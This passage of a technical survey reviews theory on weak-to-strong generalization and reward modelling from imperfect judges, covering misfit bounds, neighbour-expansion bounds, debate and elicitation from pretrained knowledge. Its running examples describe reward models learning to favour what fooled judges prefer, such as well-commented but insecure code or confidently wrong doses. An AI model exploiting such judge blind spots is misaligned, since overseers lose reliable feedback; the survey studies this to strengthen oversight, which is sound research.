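The two-worlds argument fails if the algorithm receives information that differs between the worlds. The most direct way to get such information is to send hard prompts to better judges. A security specialist who recognises the safer program 80% of the time gives labels with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, which reduces the number of labels needed in the earlier calculation from 230 to 26. But someone must know which prompts to send, and for a sufficiently capable model there may be no such specialist.

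*CleanRM* (2026) uses a few clean labels to estimate a separate error rate for each example, which could help a developer decide where to use the specialists. Its theorem shows that the estimated rates converge to the true ones, but assumes that the preferences the method recovers already converge to the true preferences. It also assumes that both possible true preferences occur among the examples close to any given one. Much of the difficulty is in meeting these assumptions, and clean labels on easy prompts don't justify them for hard prompts.

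Showing judges more of what happened works when their mistakes come from missing information. If the log recorded whether the assistant had suppressed errors, judges would score hiding them at 3 points, its true value, and logging them would score higher. This assumes that the developer knows what to record, that the model can't tamper with the record, and that the judges understand what they see. Lang and Forré point out that a person can read every line of a mathematical proof and still not know whether it is correct.

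A developer can also test the judges. Biechy and colleagues show how an observer could detect confirmation bias by making an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased user who was already confident in it explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. A developer could do the equivalent for preference labels by planting responses with known errors. But the test can fail to detect a bias that doesn't depend on what the user already believes. For example, a user who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure would respond to the forced failures exactly as an unbiased user does.

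Modelling the judge means interpreting each label in light of what the judge believed had happened. Lang and Forré describe a judge's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program works and whether it has comments, and assume that a program's value is the sum of the values of its features. Suppose a judge believes that every commented program works, and scores such programs 5. We can't tell from these scores how much of the 5 is for working and how much is for the comments. If the judge also gives a 4 to an uncommented program after watching it run correctly, then working is worth 4 and comments are worth 1. A commented program that doesn't work is therefore worth 1, although this judge would give it a 5, believing that it works.

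In general, Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines every outcome's value if weighted sums of the judge's beliefs can reproduce every combination of features that can occur. The developer only needs a model of the judge that is flexible enough to include the true one. But the theorem assumes that the developer knows the real features of each outcome. In the example, someone has to know that the commented program doesn't work, which the judge failed to notice. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of a large pretrained model might supply the features, but leave this for future experiments.

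Assisted judging, such as debate, tries to get that knowledge from the models. If program A has a flaw, an opposing model can point to the line that contains it, and the judge only has to check that line. The labels then differ between the two worlds, provided that the opponent finds the flaw, the judge can follow the explanation, and a dishonest opponent can't leave the judge guessing by making an equally convincing accusation against a secure program. One hypothesis that would help, which UK AISI lists as an open problem, is that adding consistent rules for debaters to check each other against would eliminate false arguments faster than true ones.

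Assumptions about which rewards are plausible can also break the tie. Lang and Forré describe a simulated hand that presses a button on a two-by-two grid, while the judge watches from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower one. A reward of 1 for pressing in one position and −1 for pressing in its mirror image cancels out for the judge, so the feedback can't rule it out. If the developer assumes that only pressing can earn a reward and that mirror-image positions earn the same reward, the feedback determines the reward completely.

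*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) relies on variation between datasets instead. If correct answers tend to be longer in one dataset and shorter in another, a model can learn that length doesn't matter. The theorem assumes that irrelevant features like length have no effect on the reward labels once the relevant features are fixed. This assumption is reasonable when length and correctness merely happen to coincide, but it excludes judges who favour long answers, because their bias would appear in every dataset.

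A strong model may already have learned from pretraining which program is secure, and this could distinguish the two worlds without better labels. Its pretraining data would have to differ between them, for instance by including documentation of the flaw in only one. Training would also have to make the model write the secure program rather than the one that judges like, even though both goals produce the same labels on every prompt where the judges are right.

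## How a student can beat its teacher: bounds from disagreement and from neighbouring examples

A strong student can improve on its weak supervisor, or teacher, without labels better than the teacher's. This can happen when the student can represent the right answers but can't reproduce all of the teacher's mistakes. One group of theorems measures the improvement by how much the student disagrees with its teacher. Another derives it from similarities between wrongly and correctly labelled examples.

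### Gain from disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a student that predicts a number for each input, such as the solubility of a molecule. Pretraining has given the student a fixed set of features, and training on the teacher's labels adjusts only the last step, which turns the features into a prediction. Let $t$ be the true function, $w$ the teacher and $s$ the trained student, and let $d(f, g) = \mathbb{E}[(f(x) - g(x))^2]$ be the average squared difference between two functions. The theorem has three assumptions:

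1. Training finds the function $s$ in the student's class with the smallest $d(s, w)$.
2. The class is convex, so any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in it. Linear functions of the features have this property.
3. The true function $t$ is in the class, a condition called realisability.

Then

$$d(s, t) \;\le\; d(w, t) - d(s, w).$$

The last term is the misfit, the disagreement between student and teacher that remains after training. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. The theorem holds for any teacher, whatever pattern its errors follow.

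The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Expanding the teacher's error around $s$ gives

$$d(w, t) = d(w, s) + d(s, t) + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w - s)(s - t)\big],$$

so it is enough to show that the last term is not negative. Take a small step from $s$ towards the truth, to $s + \lambda(t - s)$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. This is a weighted average of $s$ and $t$, so it belongs to the class and can't be closer to the teacher than $s$ is. Therefore

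$$d(w, s) \;\le\; d(w, s) + 2\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w - s)(s - t)\big] + \lambda^2 d(s, t).$$

Subtracting $d(w, s)$, dividing by $\lambda$ and letting $\lambda$ shrink to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[(w - s)(s - t)] \ge 0$. Geometrically, $s$ is the projection of the teacher onto the student's class, and the angle at $s$ between the teacher and the truth is at least 90 degrees.

For example, suppose two responses have the same content in different words, and both deserve a score of 0.8. The teacher scores them 0.9 and 0.3, for an average squared error of 0.13. If the student's features are identical for the two responses, it must give both the same score, and the best fit is 0.6. The misfit between student and teacher is then 0.09, and the student's error is 0.04, which equals the teacher's error minus the misfit. But if the teacher had scored both responses 0.3, the student would have done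 the same, so the misfit would be zero and the student's error would equal the teacher's.

A developer can measure the misfit without true labels, but if realisability fails, the misfit can be a loss instead of a gain. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles in their simulations, so that a model with good features taught one with poor features, the misfit matched the amount by which the student was worse than its teacher. The same thing happened with the original roles when they cut the pretraining data from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each. The larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one, which made it the weaker model in the theory's sense despite its size.

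A second theorem allows for a finite number of labels $n$ and for a target slightly outside the class. If the best function in the class has error $\varepsilon$, the bound has extra terms proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $n^{-1/4}$. Halving the $n^{-1/4}$ term takes 16 times as many labels. Ignoring constants, the $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ term is 0.1 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which would be enough to cancel a misfit of 0.08.

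This gap appears in an experiment on real molecules, in which Charikar and colleagues used eight small teachers to label Lipop, a dataset on how readily molecules dissolve in fat. For every teacher, the student's true error was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the teacher's error minus the misfit, so the simple inequality did not hold exactly. Teacher error minus misfit still helped in choosing a teacher, since the teacher with the smallest value (0.90) produced the best student, with an error of 1.07. But calculating it requires the teacher's true error, which is unknown when the teacher is a human judging answers that nobody can check.

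### Students that copy

If the student's class contains the teacher's function, that function is the closest fit to the teacher, so the student copies it. The misfit is then zero and the theorem guarantees no gain. The class therefore has to contain the truth but exclude the teacher's function. Making the student larger makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a limit in the other direction for classification. With errors measured by KL divergence,

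$$\mathrm{KL}(t, s) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(t, w) - C\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(w, s)},$$

where each term is an average over inputs and $C$ is a constant. Training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(w, s)$, the very disagreement that the student needs in order to improve. In experiments on preference pairs about harmlessness, Yao and colleagues trained students for more epochs to bring them closer to their teachers, and the students' accuracy fell towards the teachers' accuracy. GPT-2-XL even fell below its teacher, the much smaller GPT-2-Base, which was right on 90.95% of pairs. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider family of losses: a student that overfits unlimited weak labels ends up performing like its teacher.

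Something must therefore stop the student from copying the teacher completely. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), existing theories rely on a student with more capacity than the teacher, on stronger or different regularisation (a penalty on complicated solutions), or on stopping training early. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) study two-layer networks with random features, where the student and teacher differ only in width. For a particularly simple target, they find that the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. The result relies on an approximation of how the random features behave, and the improvement can be smaller or absent for other targets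 and stopping times.

### From squared loss to preference probabilities

Reward models normally learn probabilities by minimising cross-entropy, and the theorem above covers only squared loss. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend it to Bregman divergences. These measure how far a convex curve lies above its tangent line. The curve $x^2$ gives the squared difference, and another choice gives KL divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student. The projection argument still works, and if the class is convex and contains the truth, then on average over inputs

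$$\mathrm{KL}(t \,\|\, s) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(t \,\|\, w) - \mathrm{KL}(s \,\|\, w).$$

The order of the arguments matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. The theorem applies to a student that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(s \,\|\, w)$, known as reverse KL, but ordinary cross-entropy training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(w \,\|\, s)$.

Suppose two comparisons are equivalent, and the first response should win 80% of the time in both. The teacher gives that response a 0.9 probability of winning in one and 0.3 in the other, but the student must give the same probability for both. Training with reverse KL averages the teacher's log-odds and gives 0.66, while ordinary training averages the probabilities and gives 0.60.

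| | Student's answer | Teacher's error | Student's error | Gain | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.66 | 0.289 | 0.046 | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.60 | 0.289 | 0.092 | 0.198 | 0.205 |

Both students improve on the teacher, but the ordinary student gains less than its misfit, so the inequality fails if we just reverse the misfit term. Yao and colleagues prove a version for the ordinary direction in a regression setting, but they need an extra assumption about the models' confidence and also measure the errors in the opposite direction.

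Convexity is also harder to satisfy. A standard classifier applies the logistic function to a linear score, and the average of two such functions usually doesn't have the same form, so the class of these classifiers isn't convex. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by training a weighted mixture of $k$ classifiers on the same features. The inequality then holds up to an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$, provided the classifiers' probabilities don't get too close to 0 or 1. They used $k = 100$ in their experiments.

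In experiments with GPT-2 models on four language datasets, the student always had a lower test loss than its teacher, and larger students had more misfit and lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the student's gain over its teacher, mainly because even students trained on true labels could not represent the target exactly. When Mulgund and Pabbaraju replaced the true labels in the evaluation with the predictions of the best strong model, a target that a strong model can represent exactly, the misfit and the gain agreed much better. They left out Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences because earlier results on it were so noisy that no model seemed to beat random guessing.

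Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, tested preference data. They independently proved the reverse-KL inequality for convex classes, with a finite-sample version whose label-dependent error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. They suggest that training only the last linear layer satisfies the convexity condition, but Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that this makes the set of scores convex, not the set of probabilities. In the experiments, small GPT-2 models labelled 4,000 pairs, drawn from either harmlessness or helpfulness data, to train larger ones. Reverse KL produced a more accurate student than ordinary KL in all 12 combinations of models and data. With the reverse losses, the student at least matched its teacher in 10 of the 12.

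A lower loss also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Suppose the first response in both comparisons should win only 30% of the time, and the teacher gives it 0.3 in one and 0.999 in the other. The teacher picks the better response in one of the two comparisons. A reverse-KL student that must give both comparisons the same probability settles on 0.95 and picks the worse response both times. Its average KL error is still lower, 1.56 compared with 2.11, because the teacher's 0.999 prediction greatly raises the teacher's average. A person who is completely sure of a false claim makes the same kind of mistake as this teacher. Yao and colleagues warn that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise and biases in the teacher's predictions.

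### Correcting labels through their neighbours

Hunter Lang and colleagues explain improvement without assuming squared loss or a convex class. They use two names for what a student can do better than its teacher:

- **Pseudolabel correction** means that the student is more accurate than the teacher on the examples that the teacher labelled.
- **Coverage expansion** means that the student also does well on examples that the teacher left unlabelled. "Coverage" here refers to which examples have labels, not to which responses a policy produces.

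The running example is a crude teacher for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label if the counts are equal. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule perfectly and learn nothing else. A student with features from a pretrained language model can't fit the rule exactly, because when a bad review uses "incredible" sarcastically, most of its other features still look negative.

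The theory formalises this with neighbours, which in the experiments are paraphrases of a review. It requires the student to be robust, which means that it gives neighbours the same answer. It also requires expansion, which means that wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours. More precisely, among examples with the same true label, take any large enough set of correctly labelled ones that the student gets right and answers robustly. If this set is a share $v$ of the correctly labelled examples, its neighbours must include at least a share $cv$ of the wrongly labelled ones. The constant $c$ measures the strength of the expansion.

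Suppose a robust student gives the right answer to a correctly labelled review. It then gives the same answer to a wrongly labelled paraphrase of that review, contradicting the teacher. To reproduce the wrong label, it would have to get the correctly labelled review wrong. A robust student that fits the teacher's mistakes therefore loses accuracy on examples the teacher labelled correctly.

In one example, the teacher mislabels 20 of 100 positive reviews, and the student disagrees with the teacher on 23. Assume also that $c = 1$ and that the student is robust everywhere. In the worst case under these conditions, the student is right on 76 of the 80 correctly labelled reviews, or 95%. By the neighbour condition, it must also be right on at least 95% of the 20 mislabelled reviews, which is 19. Its 23 disagreements are therefore with 4 correct labels and 19 wrong ones, and it makes only 5 mistakes.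 Without the neighbour condition, it could have copied all 20 wrong labels and also missed 23 of the other reviews, making 43 mistakes.

In general, let $\alpha$ be the teacher's error rate on a group of labelled examples with the same true label, $e$ the share on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and $u$ the share on which the student is not robust. Then

$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \frac{e - \alpha(2c' - 1) + 2c'\alpha u}{1 - 2c'\alpha}, \qquad c' = \frac{c}{1 - \alpha + c\alpha}.$$

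The theorem also assumes that the teacher is right on more than half of each group, and that $e$ and $u$ are not too large. With the numbers above, the formula gives 5%. If $c$ falls to 0.5, the bound rises to 27%, which is worse than the teacher's 20%. If $c$ is zero, the bound becomes $e + \alpha$, the elementary bound that holds for any student.

Lang and colleagues compared this bound with results on real film reviews, using the worst of five training runs:

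| Labelled reviews | Expansion $c$ | Teacher's error | Disagreement | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The bound correctly separates the group where the student improved on its teacher from the group where it did not. This is encouraging evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from one simple task, and measuring the expansion required true labels.

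Earlier theories with similar conditions required the student to give most examples the same answer as all of their neighbours, which ordinary language models don't do. Lang and colleagues also prove a version in which most examples need only get the same answer as most of their neighbours, but it requires that the expansion not depend on a few unusual links between examples. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) proposes that the expansion comes from examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the weak teacher can recognise, and a hard one, which only the strong student can use. Labels based on the easy pattern can then teach the student to use the hard one.

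### Examples the teacher did not label

The same reasoning applies to unlabelled reviews. If a robust student is wrong about one, it is also wrong about its correctly labelled neighbours, and those mistakes appear as disagreements with the teacher. Low disagreement on labelled examples therefore limits the errors on unlabelled ones. The bound is

$$\text{error on unlabelled examples} \;\le\; \Big(1 + \frac{\alpha}{1 - 2\alpha}\Big)u' + \max\Big(q,\; \frac{e - c\alpha}{c(1 - 2\alpha)}\Big),$$

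where $u'$ is the share of unlabelled examples on which the student is not robust, and $q$ is the size below which a set of examples need not expand. This version requires unlabelled examples to have enough wrongly labelled neighbours as well as correctly labelled ones. That sounds odd, but it ensures that a student that is right about the unlabelled examples will contradict the teacher's bad labels. The observed disagreement then has an innocent explanation, and less of it can come from the student's own errors.

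With $\alpha = 0.2$, $e = 0.23$, $c = 1$ and a negligible $q$, a fully robust student misclassifies at most 5% of the examples it never saw in training. With $c = 0.5$ the bound is 43%, close to the 50% error rate of random guessing. In the film review experiment, the bounds were 37% for unlabelled negative reviews and 33% for unlabelled positive ones, and the student's actual error rates were 16% and 29%.

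Older theory of weak supervision missed both effects because it left out the student. Much of it studied how to combine several crude rules into one label, or treated wrong labels as random noise. One influential analysis assumed that once we know the weak label, the text of a review contains no further information about the true one, which would make training a student on the text pointless. The result with the $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$ bound counts every unlabelled example as an error. If rules with a 10% error rate label 30% of reviews, it gives an error bound of $0.3 \times 0.36 + 0.7$, or about 81%, although random guessing would be wrong on only half of the unlabelled reviews. Neither analysis accounts for the difference between the student that counts words and the one with pretrained features.

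### Reward differences and convexity

In preference data, each input is a pair of responses, and the student predicts from the difference between their rewards. If the reward is a linear function of fixed features, so is the difference, and the class of reward differences is convex. The squared-loss theorem would then apply directly if judges reported how many points better one response is, but RLHF judges usually report only which one they prefer.

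Measuring misfit against those choices can be misleading. Suppose judges choose response A 60% of the time and the student predicts 0.6. The student has copied the judges perfectly, but the average squared difference between its prediction and their individual choices, coded as 1 and 0, is 0.24. That figure reflects an improvement over a single judge's choice, which averaging would also achieve, but not over the judges' collective view. To measure misfit with the collective view, a developer needs an estimate of how often judges choose each response, which a single label per pair does not give. Experiments with a language model as teacher avoid this problem because the model outputs a probability.

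The mixture of classifiers that restores convexity also creates a difficulty for RLHF, because a mixture of reward models may not correspond to any single reward model. Suppose one reward model scores response A 4 points above both B and C, and another scores both A and B 4 points above C. An equal mixture gives A a 74% chance of beating B, B a 74% chance of beating C, and A a 98% chance of beating C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 74% corresponds to a gap of 1.05 points, so A should be 2.1 points above C, but 98% corresponds to a gap of 4. No single set of rewards fits all three probabilities. The guarantee therefore covers a model that predicts preferences between pairs, while standard policy training needs one score for each response. Averaging the two models' scores would give each response one score, but the theorem doesn't cover that average.

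Realisability fails in the same way if people disagree. A population split evenly between the two reward models above would produce exactly those percentages, so no single Bradley–Terry reward model could match the true preference rates, however good its features.

### Human errors that a student would copy

The misfit theorem helps least with errors that a strong student can easily represent. Suppose judges add a point for thorough comments, whether or not a program is secure, and the student has features for both comments and security. The student can then fit the judges' reward exactly, including the extra point, so the misfit is zero even though the student could represent the true reward. A weaker representation with no feature for comments might have prevented the student from copying this error, but developers can't count on a large language model lacking that feature.

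Even when the teacher's errors are random, the student can fail to improve on its teacher. In the earlier example with calculations and citations, the reward model fitted the noisy win rates exactly, so its misfit on the training pairs was zero, yet it ranked the wrong response higher in a new pair.

The neighbour condition handles some biases better. Suppose judges accept a wrong medication dosage when the response sounds confident, but check it when the response sounds tentative. A confident response with the wrong dosage then has a tentative paraphrase that the judges label correctly. A student that ignores tone must give both versions the same label, and if the correct labels are more common, it fits the judges' labels best by choosing the correct one. But the labels favour confident responses, so a flexible student could fit them better by learning to use tone, just as the word-counting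 student learned to use "incredible". Lang and colleagues recommend looking for a student that fits the weak labels while staying as robust as possible. For preference data, this could mean penalising a reward model when rewriting both responses in the same tone changes which one it scores higher.

Rewriting a program doesn't help if judges can't recognise its security flaw in any version. If judges choose the commented program when only one has comments, and guess when both or neither do, the wrongly labelled pairs have few reliably labelled neighbours. The constant $c$ is then close to zero, and the bound is no better than the elementary bound. As in the two-worlds argument, one can't detect this from the labels alone.

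Neighbours are also hard to define for code. A paraphrase of a film review nearly always has the same sentiment, but changing one character in a program can create a security flaw. If neighbours are programs with similar text, a student that correctly distinguishes the safe version from the flawed one counts as not robust, and the bound gets worse. Neighbours would have to be programs that behave the same way, but reliably identifying those would already solve much of the judges' problem.

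## Guarantees that rest on what the strong model already knows

If a strong model has already learned to write secure programs during pretraining, later training only has to get the model to use that skill. Researchers call this elicitation, and it can take far less information than teaching the skill from scratch.

Suppose pretraining has left a model with 16 candidate rules for choosing the better of two programs. One rule is always right, and any two rules disagree on half of all pairs. A weak supervisor labels 1,000 pairs and gets 60% of them right, with mistakes unrelated to any of the rules. The correct rule then matches about 600 labels and each of the others about 500, give or take 16. If the model adopts the rule that matches the most labels, it will almost certainly be right every time, even though its supervisor was wrong on 400 pairs.

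This works only if the correct rule is among the 16 and no wrong rule, such as "prefer the program with more comments", fits the labels better.

### The pretrained model as a mixture of concepts

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, treat a pretrained model as a mixture of $K$ hidden "concepts", such as personas. The model picks concept $k$ with probability $\alpha_k$ and then answers accordingly. In the mathematical version a prompt $x$ is a vector, an answer $y$ is a number, and

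$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\, \mathcal{N}\big(y;\ \beta_k^\top x,\ \sigma^2\big),$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell curve centred on $\beta_k^\top x$ and the vector $\beta_k$ defines the concept. The developer wants answers from one particular concept, $k^*$. The weak teacher uses that concept imperfectly. Either its labels contain extra random noise, or they come from a distorted vector $\beta^w$. The theory assumes that the concept vectors are all perpendicular to each other, and that $\beta^w$ is perpendicular to every concept except the right one. The teacher's errors therefore never resemble another concept that the student knows.

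In the running example, the developer wants GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate. The teacher is Falcon-7B, a small model instructed to talk that way. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon-7B named John Wayne, in a pirate voice. The correct answer is Paul Newman, so the label has the right style but is factually wrong.

Plain fine-tuning fits the weak labels while staying fairly close to the pretrained model. With a distorted teacher and plenty of data, the fine-tuned student lies on the straight line between the pretrained model's average behaviour and the teacher's. Suppose the pretrained model is 1 km north of the target and the teacher is 1 km east of it. The point on the line nearest the target is halfway along, about 0.71 km from the target. The theory measures error by squared distance, so a student at that point has an error of 0.5, compared with 1 for the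 teacher. The student can't reach the target even with more labels, because they don't move the line.

The line always misses the target because the errors of the pretrained model and the teacher can't cancel. The inner product of these errors is $(1 - \alpha_{k^*})(1 - \beta_{k^*}^\top \beta^w)$, which is never negative, so the errors are at most 90 degrees apart.

Fine-tuning can also make the model worse. If the pretrained model starts only 0.3 km from the crossroads and fine-tuning moves it halfway to the same teacher, it ends up 0.52 km from the crossroads.

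This happened in the experiments, where the strong models became much less accurate after fine-tuning on the small models' pirate answers. The drop was larger with worse teachers. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the untuned GPT-3.5 listed several, while the fine-tuned version replied in a pirate voice that it would find some but gave none. In mathematics, three small models each taught GPT-3.5 on two datasets. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did not beat the untuned version in any of the six cases, even though the teachers had been trained on correct solutions. Somerstep and colleagues point out that the original weak-to-strong experiments compared the student with its teacher but not with the untuned student.

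### Refining the labels before training

Their alternative is to have the strong model rewrite the labels first.

1. Give the untuned strong model a prompt that contains several of the teacher's questions and answers, followed by a new question.
2. Record the strong model's own answer to the new question.
3. Do the same for many questions, then fine-tune the strong model on the answers it gave.

The teacher's examples show the model which concept to use, and the facts come from the model's own knowledge. For example, when GPT-3.5's prompt contained examples in pirate speak, it answered in pirate speak and said that Paul Newman played Billy the Kid.

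The theory treats step 2 as Bayesian inference. The model starts with the weights $\alpha_k$ and updates them according to how well each concept explains the $n$ examples in the prompt. For a distorted teacher, the final error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n_{\mathrm{re}}} + \sum_{k \neq k^*} \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_{k^*}}\, e^{-n\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{(\beta_{k^*}^\top \beta^w)^2}{36\,\sigma^2}.$$

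The first term is the usual error from fitting $d$ parameters to $n_{\mathrm{re}}$ refined labels. The second comes from the chance that the model infers the wrong concept. Suppose the right concept has 5% of the starting weight, $\sigma$ is 1 and the overlap $\beta_{k^*}^\top \beta^w$ is 0.6. The second term is then about 7 with 100 examples in the prompt, which is too large to guarantee anything, and below 0.001 with 1,000. Halving the overlap quadruples the number of examples needed. If the pretrained model lacks the right concept, $\alpha_{k^*}$ is zero and the bound is infinite.

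Somerstep and colleagues compared refinement with two other methods for teaching GPT-4o-mini to talk like a pirate. In bootstrapping, the small model trains GPT-3.5, which then trains GPT-4o-mini. In the other method, GPT-4o-mini trains on two answers to each question, the teacher's and its own. GPT-4o graded the results from 1 to 10 on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. These are averages over four teachers:

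| Method | TruthfulQA, content | TruthfulQA, style | AlpacaEval, content | AlpacaEval, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Training on both answers | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

Refinement is the only method that did reasonably well on both content and style, though its style score on AlpacaEval was only 4.1 with Falcon as the teacher. On the mathematics datasets, it improved GPT-3.5 but helped GPT-4o-mini only a little.

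A pirate voice is easy to elicit because any large model knows how pirates talk in films, and a factual error doesn't make an answer sound like another persona. Mistakes by human judges may be more misleading. In an extension to more realistic language models, Somerstep and colleagues have to assume that the teacher's flawed answers don't look exactly like one of the student's other concepts. Judges who reward code comments when they mean to reward security come close to violating this assumption.

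These students learn by imitating written answers, while RLHF learns from comparisons. Somerstep and colleagues liken the pull towards the pretrained model in their theory to RLHF's KL penalty, but the two behave differently. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward, which can preserve knowledge that averaging would destroy.

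For example, suppose a reference model writes formally 10% of the time and gets medication doses right 95% of the time in either style. Judges score formal answers 1 point higher and can't assess doses. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy writes formally more than 99.9% of the time, and its doses are still right 95% of the time. But if the judges also give wrong doses an extra half point, perhaps because they sound more decisive, the doses are right only 11% of the time. Preference training can therefore elicit knowledge that the judges lack, as long as the judges have no preference about the things they can't assess.

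### An idealised procedure that converges

In 2025 Somerstep and colleagues extended the model to targets that mix several concepts in new proportions. They proved that plain weak training and refinement can both stay biased even with unlimited data. Refinement fails because the strong model sometimes infers the wrong concept from its prompt. If that happens 10% of the time, 10% of the refined labels come from the wrong concept, however many the developer collects. This is compatible with the 2024 bound, where the error vanishes as the number of examples in each prompt grows, because the 2025 analysis keeps the prompts the same length while the dataset grows.

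They also describe a procedure that does converge to the target. It is a kind of deconvolution, which separates a blended signal into its sources.

1. Fit a mixture to the pretrained strong model's answers, to learn how the strong model carries out each concept.
2. Fit a mixture to the teacher's answers, to learn how often the teacher uses each concept.
3. Match each of the teacher's concepts to the most similar one in the strong model.
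4. Combine the strong model's concepts with the teacher's proportions.

Suppose the strong model writes about medicine casually 90% of the time and formally 10%, with correct doses in both styles. The teacher is formal 80% of the time and gets doses wrong. The procedure produces a model that is formal 80% of the time and gets doses right. The teacher's mistakes affect what it writes under each concept (here, a style) but not how often it uses each one, and the last step keeps only those frequencies.

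The proof requires that no two different mixtures produce the same answers. Otherwise, the first two steps have no unique solution. For one standard model of text, Somerstep and colleagues guarantee this by assuming, among other things, that every hidden state can produce some word that no other state can. The teacher's version of each concept must also be clearly closer to its counterpart in the strong model than to any other concept. Finally, the strong model must carry out the target concepts perfectly, because the procedure can't correct the strong model's errors.

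Nobody could run the full procedure on a large language model, because it needs a known formula for the distribution of answers under each concept, and no such formula exists for free text. Even in the simple regression model, the proven error bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 256 times as much data. Step 2 also needs a sample of the teacher's own answers, which RLHF does not supply, because a preference label only records a choice between answers that a model wrote.

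A crude version worked in a small test with GPT-4o-mini. Somerstep and colleagues sorted the strong model's answers into clusters by persona, picked the cluster most similar to the weak data, and fine-tuned the model on it. The model learned the persona without losing accuracy, while refinement preserved accuracy but didn't fully transfer the persona. The fine-tuning data contained no weak answers, so the model couldn't learn the teacher's factual errors from it. To do the same for secure programs, a developer would need a cluster of secure programs, and judges whose examples were closer to that cluster than to the cluster of well-commented programs.

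### A theorem about reward models

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student that learns a reward, which brings them closer to RLHF. They represent a prompt and its response as a vector $x$ with $d$ dimensions, and assume that the true reward is a sum over $K$ tasks:

$$r^*(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k^*\big(\theta_k^\top x\big).$$

The feature $\theta_k$ is a direction in this space, and the function $r_k^*$ turns a response's position along that direction into points. Pretraining has narrowed each feature down to a known $s$-dimensional subspace, but the strong model hasn't yet learned the right direction within it. The weak model is a small network that specialises in one target task and already has nearly the right direction for it.

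During training, the strong model generates inputs that lie almost entirely in the target task's subspace, and the weak model scores them. The algorithm limits each score $z$ to a narrow range, transforms it to $z e^z$, and updates the first layer of the strong network. After about $s^{3/2}$ inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors, a constant fraction of the neurons for the target task align with the target feature to within an error of about $s^{-1/2}$.

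The number of inputs needed scales as $s^{3/2}$, which is about 1,450 for $s = 128$, and doesn't depend on $d$. Standard fine-tuning draws inputs from all $d$ dimensions and needs about $d^{\,p-1}$ of them, where $p$ measures how well hidden the signal is. For $d = 1{,}024$ and $p = 4$, that is about a billion inputs.

Part of the saving comes from transforming the scores. A neuron's initial alignment with the target feature is about $s^{-1/2}$, or 0.09 here. In standard training, the push towards that feature is proportional to the alignment raised to the power $p - 1$, which is 0.0007. After the transformation, the push is proportional to the alignment itself, so the neuron starts moving much sooner.

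The strong model also retains the features it learned for other tasks. Almost all the inputs lie in the target's subspace, so they barely affect neurons for other tasks if those neurons point mostly outside that subspace and either outnumber the target's neurons or carry less weight in the reward. Standard fine-tuning can pull neurons for a similar task towards the target feature, so the model loses the other feature. In a simulation with two correlated features, the target neurons trained with weak supervision reached an alignment of about 0.95 in 10,000 steps, and the other task's neurons stayed at about 1.0 with their own feature. With standard fine-tuning, the target neurons had not converged after 20 million steps, and the other task's neurons had drifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the wrong feature.

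This comparison doesn't show that weak labels are better than true ones, because the two methods use different inputs and transform the scores differently. A developer with true scores for the same inputs could also use the faster algorithm. The alignment that the theorem guarantees for the student on the target task can't be better than its weak teacher's, but the student has the advantage of retaining its knowledge of the other tasks.

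How well the assumptions describe RLHF varies a great deal:

| Assumption | Could an RLHF practitioner defend it? |
|---|---|
| Inputs follow a Gaussian distribution | Not literally, though it is a common simplification in this field |
| The reward is a sum of separate qualities | Partly, but a polite tone adds nothing to an answer with a fatal dose |
| Pretraining has identified a small subspace that contains the target feature | Yes, for qualities that often appear in the pretraining data |
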